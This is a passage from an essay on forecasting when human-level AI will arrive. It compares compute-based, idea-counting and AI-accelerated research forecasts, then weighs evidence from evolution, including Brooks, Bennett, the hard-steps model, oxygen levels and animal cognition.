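The method is appealing because a computer vision specialist has watched her field for 20 years but has no special knowledge of the year 2060. Its weakness is that she still has to estimate the whole distance, including the part nobody has covered yet. A language specialist in 2012 might reasonably have answered 10%, yet ChatGPT was writing essays a decade later.

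Adding up progress by subfield also misses methods that work in many subfields. Researchers in translation, summarising and question answering used to rely on separate techniques, until language models improved all three together. Hanson's method would give a fair forecast if progress stayed as steady and as divided between subfields as it was before 2012, but progress in language did not. His survey was also small and informal.

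### Forecasts from brain-scale computing power

Other forecasters estimate how much computing the brain does and when machines will be able to do as much. They hardly count missing ideas, because they assume that researchers will find suitable algorithms around that time.

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that also detected edges and movement. He judged that matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In 1988 he predicted human-level machines by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg reasoned similarly and predicted the late 2020s.

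The fastest supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in the 2000s but did not become intelligent. Even with hardware that can run a mind, researchers need to know what software to run on it, and a neural network has to learn before it can do anything useful.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated how much computing it would take to train a human-level system. One of her estimates, or "anchors", is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. Her highest anchor is the computation evolution needed to produce the brain, which Epoch AI gives as up to 10⁵² operations. She weighted the anchors and combined them with trends in the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and companies' willingness to spend. Epoch AI gives the resulting median date as 2052.

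With computing power growing this fast, even a large error in the estimate of how much AGI needs changes the date by only a few years. Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁶ operations, AGI needs 10³⁰, and improvements in hardware and algorithms, together with bigger budgets, multiply the effective amount by ten every year. AGI would then be four years away. If it needed 10³⁶ instead, a million times as much, it would take only six more years. This assumes that the growth continues, but budgets can rise tenfold only a few times before they exceed what the world can spend.

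Cotra's method counts new ideas as steady gains in efficiency. This works for any idea that saves computing power, because a company without the idea can use a larger machine instead. The method fails if a faculty needs a structure that no amount of training can supply, which may be true of lasting memory.

### What if AI finds the missing ideas?

Many forecasters now expect AI systems to do much of the remaining research. If these forecasters are right, people only have to build a system good enough at AI research to find whatever ideas are still missing.

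In the waiting-time calculation for three simultaneous searches, suppose that AI doubles the speed of research after two years. The next two years then count as four, so the teams do six years of work in four, and the chance of finding all three ideas rises from 25% to 47%. If research instead becomes four times as fast after two years, the chance is 77%.

Hassabis told Axios that the leading laboratories are all focused on systems that speed up their own development. In May 2026 he saw "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents made engineers much more productive but systems were not yet improving on their own.

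The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, models the process in three stages. AI first takes over coding at an AI company. It then acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing good research directions and learning from experiments. Once it matches the best human researchers at this, it can improve AI without them. Kokotajlo thinks the two most plausible limits of current methods are in continual learning and learning from little data, but he is not sure that AI needs either ability to speed up research dramatically.

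One objection is that faster coding speeds up only part of the work. If a researcher spends half her time writing code and half waiting for experiments to run, an AI that writes the code instantly makes her only twice as fast. The AI Futures Project accounts for this limit in its model, where a shortage of computing power for experiments can slow research.

AI systems may also need the missing faculties to find the missing ideas. Scientists decide what to try next partly by drawing on years of failed attempts. An AI system without lasting memory would need to keep very good notes on its failures or work fast enough to repeat them. Coding agents have improved a great deal without such a memory, but writing a program to someone else's plan requires less of this kind of experience.

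### How the forecasts have fared

Early confident predictions about AI have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The first date Moravec predicted passed 16 years ago.

Some forecasts from the early 2000s look better, although nobody can check them yet. Kurzweil repeated his date of 2029 to Ford in 2018, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks guessed 2200. Both dates were for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Legg predicted in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years, and Hassabis said on a podcast that "we're pretty much on track", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind with Legg, so he isn't a neutral judge.

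More recent forecasts based on computing power have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to 2040 two years after her report. Davidson's 2023 model, which also allowed for AI speeding up research, gave a date of around 2040. Computing power and algorithms then both improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

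That supports the trend lines but not yet the claim that enough computing power leads to AGI. The methods that count ideas have done worse on language, where researchers made progress in ten years that Hanson's method would have spread over centuries. Those methods could still be right about lasting memory or physical skill.

A forecast can also change without any news about AI. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its model's date for fully automated coding by three to five years, and said improvements to the model explained more of the change than new evidence did. A reader who saw only the new date could easily have concluded that AI progress had slowed.

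### Two forecasts from 2026

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The group starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It estimates the horizon an automated coder would need, extends the trend to that point, and adjusts for slower growth in computing power and for AI's help with research.

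A simple version without the adjustments starts from a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double seven times, which takes until September 2028 at four months per doubling. If the coder needs ten working years, the date is October 2029.

In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published that April, Kokotajlo and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. According to the news site gentic.news, the group moved its estimate of when AI would replace human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved so quickly. The group's members don't all agree, and at the end of 2025 Lifland's own median was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of 2085 or later.

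The group's closest equivalent to AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which comes after the automated coder in its model. Lifland gives a 60% chance that AI far beyond the best humans at these tasks will follow the automated coder within three years.

The Forecasting Research Institute got a much later date from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its June 2026 report on the survey, defines AGI as AI that does better than 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. An expert who gave both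 median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

The institute itself has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks mostly measure tasks that take hours or days, while the institute's definition covers jobs in which people improve over years. An AI could replace every programmer at OpenAI and still be worse at the job of a family solicitor than a good one who has known her clients for years.

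Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2028 and 2050, but not why Hassabis expects AGI around 2030. He requires Einstein's creativity and an athlete's physical control as well as professional skill, so by his definition AGI should come later than the panel's date. He expects it about 20 years earlier because he thinks researchers will find what is missing much sooner than the panel does.

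## Does evolution show which steps are hard?

Forecasters who count missing ideas have to guess how long each one will take to find, and some researchers use evolution to estimate this. They reason that an ability that took billions of years to evolve is probably hard to build, and that one that appeared soon after others is probably a small addition to them. If so, language and abstract thought should be easier to build than sight and movement.

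### Brooks, Moravec and LeCun

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) based this argument on a list of dates. The pattern is easier to see if the 3.5 billion years since the first cells are compressed into one day.

| What appeared | Brooks's date | Time of day |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion years ago | 00:00 |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 20:14 |
| Mammals | 250 million | 22:17 |
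| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 23:53 |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 23:59 |
| Writing | Under 5,000 | The last eighth of a second |

Scientists have since revised some of these dates, but the last steps still came late and close together. Brooks concluded that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He was referring to the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

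He built robots in the same order. The lowest control layer of his robot Allen kept it away from obstacles. A second layer made it set off in a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third made it look for distant places and head for them. The lower layers kept running, so Allen still avoided people while it explored.

Brooks considered another interpretation of the dates, that symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could skip the animal stages. He rejected this interpretation because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots like his.

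Hans Moravec had drawn a similar lesson from his work on robot vision. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) argued by analogy with evolution that roving vehicles were on the direct path to human equivalence. In 1988 he observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that natural selection has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do them well without noticing the effort. In his view, abstract thought is so recent that people are still bad at it, which makes it seem harder than it is.

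Yann LeCun thinks a machine with a cat's understanding of the physical world would be most of the way to human-level intelligence, and that language would be a fairly small addition. Sutton said much the same about squirrels. How far along a cat is depends on the measure. The ancestors of cats and people separated roughly 95 million years ago, when 97% of the time since the first cells had passed. But measured by neurons in the cerebral cortex, a cat is less than 2% of the way, with about 250 million compared with about 16 billion in a person.

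The ranking of sensing and acting as harder than language has held up fairly well, since machines could write essays while robots still struggled with laundry. Brooks also expected language to be simple only once a system could sense and act. That condition has not held up, because language models learned language without doing either.

### Bennett's five advances

In his 2023 book *A Brief History of Intelligence*, the entrepreneur Max Bennett divides the evolution of the human brain into five advances. According to *Robots Doing Dishes* (2025), a review of the book, he starts by asking why AI can pass professional exams when no household robot can do the dishes.

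| Advance | Where Bennett places it | Rough date | Early counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards good things and away from bad ones | First animals with a left and a right side | 600 million years ago | Light-seeking robots, around 1950 |
| Learning from reward | First vertebrates | 500 million | A strong backgammon program, 1992 |
| Simulating events before they happen | Early mammals | Over 100 million | AlphaGo, 2016, but only for Go |
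| Modelling minds | Early primates | Over 10 million | Language models, around 2023, unreliably |
| Speaking | Early humans | 100,000 | GPT-3, 2020 |

Each advance uses the earlier ones. Simulation, for example, lets an animal learn from imagined attempts as well as real ones. Primates then began to simulate minds, including their own, and speech later let people share what they simulated.

AI's first two advances came in this order, but the later ones did not. Programs could simulate board games before language models appeared, but programs still cannot reliably simulate what happens in a kitchen. Modelling other minds seems to have come after fluent language, if it has come at all. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of tests about other people's mistaken beliefs, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman found that small changes to such tests could make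 an earlier OpenAI model fail. In the standard test, someone sees a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it holds chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that the person believed it held chocolate.

Bennett's sequence may be right about brains all the same, because an ape, unlike a language model, had no library to learn from.

### Why slow evolution need not mean a hard problem

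Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and greater intelligence often doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and that learning benefits an animal less if it is likely to die young. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Its size at birth is also limited by the mother's pelvis and by how much energy she can supply during pregnancy, whereas an engineer can enlarge a network by buying more computers.

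Much of the delay may also have come from problems that engineers don't face. Machines run on mains electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that gives cells energy. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of natural selection goes into contests, like that between immune systems and parasites, that don't increase intelligence.

Evolution also cannot produce some designs, because every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a reply to Moravec probably by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, uses this point to argue against copying neural networks merely because animals have them. For instance, no large animal has wheels, though wheels are among the simplest ways to move a load.

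Engineers can also copy a result without repeating the process that produced it, as they did when they trained language models on human writing. How long evolution took to produce the writers is weak evidence of how long that training takes.

Repeating the process would be extremely expensive. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any one time. Simulating one neuron very simply takes about 1,000 operations a second. To run a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need

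10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations a second

and the fastest computer when they wrote managed 10¹⁶. A cleverer search could save a great deal of this, but they found no good way to estimate how much.

### Observers live only where evolution succeeded

We also can't infer in any simple way from our own existence how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Whether intelligent life arises on nearly every planet that has life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who looks into the question lives on a planet where it arose.

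The physicist Brandon Carter argued from this in 1983 that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve, on average, than a star lasts. People appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun burns steadily for about 10 billion years. These times are close, but Carter knew of no reason why the time evolution takes should match a star's lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, he argued, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer, it evolves on very few planets and tends to appear late on those, as it did on ours. He suggested that our evolution included one or two "hard steps", which must happen for observers to exist but take, on average, much longer than the time available.

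Carter's model undermines the argument from dates. Hanson (1998) showed in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that, under this model, the hard steps take similar amounts of time on planets where they all succeed, even if some are much harder than others.

The reasoning is short. Say that a planet has a period T in which life can evolve, and that n hard steps must happen in order. If step i takes wᵢ years on average, its chance of happening in a brief interval dt is about dt/wᵢ. Because wᵢ is far longer than T, that chance stays almost the same throughout the period. The chance that the steps happen at particular times t₁, t₂ and so on is then about

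(dt/w₁) × (dt/w₂) × … × (dt/wₙ)

None of the times appears in this expression, so every ordered set of times within T is equally likely. The difficulties determine how many planets succeed, but they have no effect on when the steps happen on those that do. On a successful planet, the steps fall like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, and since no piece is special, each has the same average length:

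T / (n + 1)

For example, a planet might have five billion years to complete two steps, one of which takes 50 billion years on average and the other 5,000 billion. Only about one such planet in 20,000 completes both. On those planets, each step takes about 1.7 billion years on average, although one is a hundred times as hard as the other. On planets that complete four hard steps in five billion years, each step takes one billion years on average, and another billion remains at the end.

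A simulation in ak1089's *Five Locks* confirms the result. It uses Hanson's puzzle, in which someone opens five locks in turn by random guessing, and each lock is about ten times as hard as the last. Of 200 million simulated attempts, 162,767 succeeded within half an hour. In these, the two easiest locks took their usual 5 and 49 seconds, and the other three took 372, 457 and 460 seconds, leaving an average of 458 seconds. Someone who saw only the successes could not tell that the fifth lock was ten times as hard as the fourth.

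These are averages, and individual histories vary a lot. With four hard steps in five billion years, any given gap has a 15% chance of being under 200 million years and a 13% chance of being over two billion, so one planet could have both a short gap and a long one by chance.

### What the timing can still show

Easy steps still take their usual time, as the first two locks did, so the timing of our arrival can help limit how many steps were hard. Suppose life on Earth lasts 5.5 billion years in total and has 1.1 billion left, which means we arrived 80% of the way through. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8⁷, or 21%, and with 20 it is about 1%. Watson (2008) estimates that there were fewer than about ten hard steps, with a best guess of four.

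Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. With four hard steps in five billion years, the chance that the last two came within six million years of each other is about 0.5%.

This leaves room for only one hard step in the recent past, but that step could be language, so it supports Brooks less than it first seems to. The wait for language would have begun when the previous hard step was complete, perhaps with the first animals more than 550 million years ago, rather than at the split from chimpanzees. Speech could therefore have been extraordinarily unlikely even though it appeared soon after apes did.

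All this assumes a simple model in which each step has a constant chance of happening and none can be undone. The model also leaves out dead ends. If a poor design for a nervous system usually appears first and occupies every niche, evolution will get stuck on most planets, and the timing of the steps on the successful planets won't reveal this. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineers could conceivably get stuck in a similar way, though people are better than evolution at abandoning a design and starting again.

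Philosophers also disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people exist or a thousand, each in a numbered room, and someone learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she treats herself as a random pick from the people who exist. If there are ten people, all of them are in those rooms, but if there are a thousand, only 1% are, so she favours ten by 100 to 1. Under the self-indication assumption, she also treats her existence as evidence for the larger population, by 100 to 1, which leaves her with even odds.

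Under self-indication, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be more observers like us. This would largely remove Carter's worry. However, under the same rule, anyone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many such observers must be certain that there are. Shulman and Bostrom do not settle the dispute. Self-indication favours easy evolution even against very strong contrary evidence, so they use the evolutionary record mainly to work out what follows from self-sampling alone.

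### Was evolution waiting for oxygen?

Carter found it hard to explain why our arrival was delayed if no step was improbable. Mills, Macalady and colleagues answer that conditions on Earth were not yet suitable, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025).

Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between these average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. They accept that this fits the hard-steps model. The fit is not strong support, because the model predicts equal gaps only when they are averaged over many planets, and chance would usually make the gaps on a single planet more uneven than these.

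An alternative explanation is that each step became likely once conditions allowed it. Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere has stayed at or above that level only for about the last 400 million years, so people could not have lived during the first 91% of the Earth's history, however easily their brains might have evolved. Complex cells and animals also need some oxygen, so they could not have lived during roughly the first half.

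The main evidence that the candidate hard steps are improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest that some may have happened more than once, but that the other lineages died out without trace. Plants and algae got their photosynthetic structures by taking in a bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long considered this a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had died out long ago, nobody would suspect that it had happened twice. Alternatively, the first organisms to make a step may have taken up all the available space and prevented others from following.

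If Mills and colleagues are even partly right, the dates are much weaker evidence of which steps are hard. Brooks took the three billion years before fish as a sign that sensing and moving are hard, but some of that time may have passed while bacteria slowly added oxygen to the air, a delay that robot builders don't face. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and it remains uncertain how much oxygen the first animals needed.

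### Crows, octopuses and the missing faculties

Abilities that evolved several times give better evidence than dates. The selection effect guarantees only that observers' own ancestors evolved every ability the observers needed. If unrelated animals evolved the same ability, it was probably not very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories and use tools. The ancestors of crows and people separated about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

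Some birds also have something like episodic memory. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, hide both worms and peanuts. The jays prefer worms, and they looked for them after four hours. After five days, jays that had learned that worms rot looked for the peanuts instead. They remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

In slides for a talk, Shulman lists three of the possible ways to read such cases. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from this point, there may be a hard step between a crow's intelligence and a person's, or the worm-like ancestor may have had an unusually lucky brain design that its descendants could extend. Animal brains may also reach similar behaviour by methods that, like those of chess programs, don't scale up.

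This evidence suggests that memory for events and some planning are fairly easy for animals with nervous systems to evolve. Language is the best candidate for a hard step among the four faculties because it has no known second origin. This contradicts what Brooks inferred from the dates, yet language is also the faculty that AI acquired most fully. The single origin is weak evidence of difficulty, because humans may have driven out their competitors. Mills and colleagues mention the Neanderthals, whose disappearance some researchers attribute to modern humans.

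Even a worm can learn continually, but this ability can be hard to add to a machine that started from a different design. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and can learn to avoid bacteria that have made it ill. Its learning is very limited, and it has few skills to lose, but it learns throughout its life because experience changes the connections that control its behaviour. Engineers froze the equivalent connections in language models for practical reasons, and they now find it hard to let them change safely.
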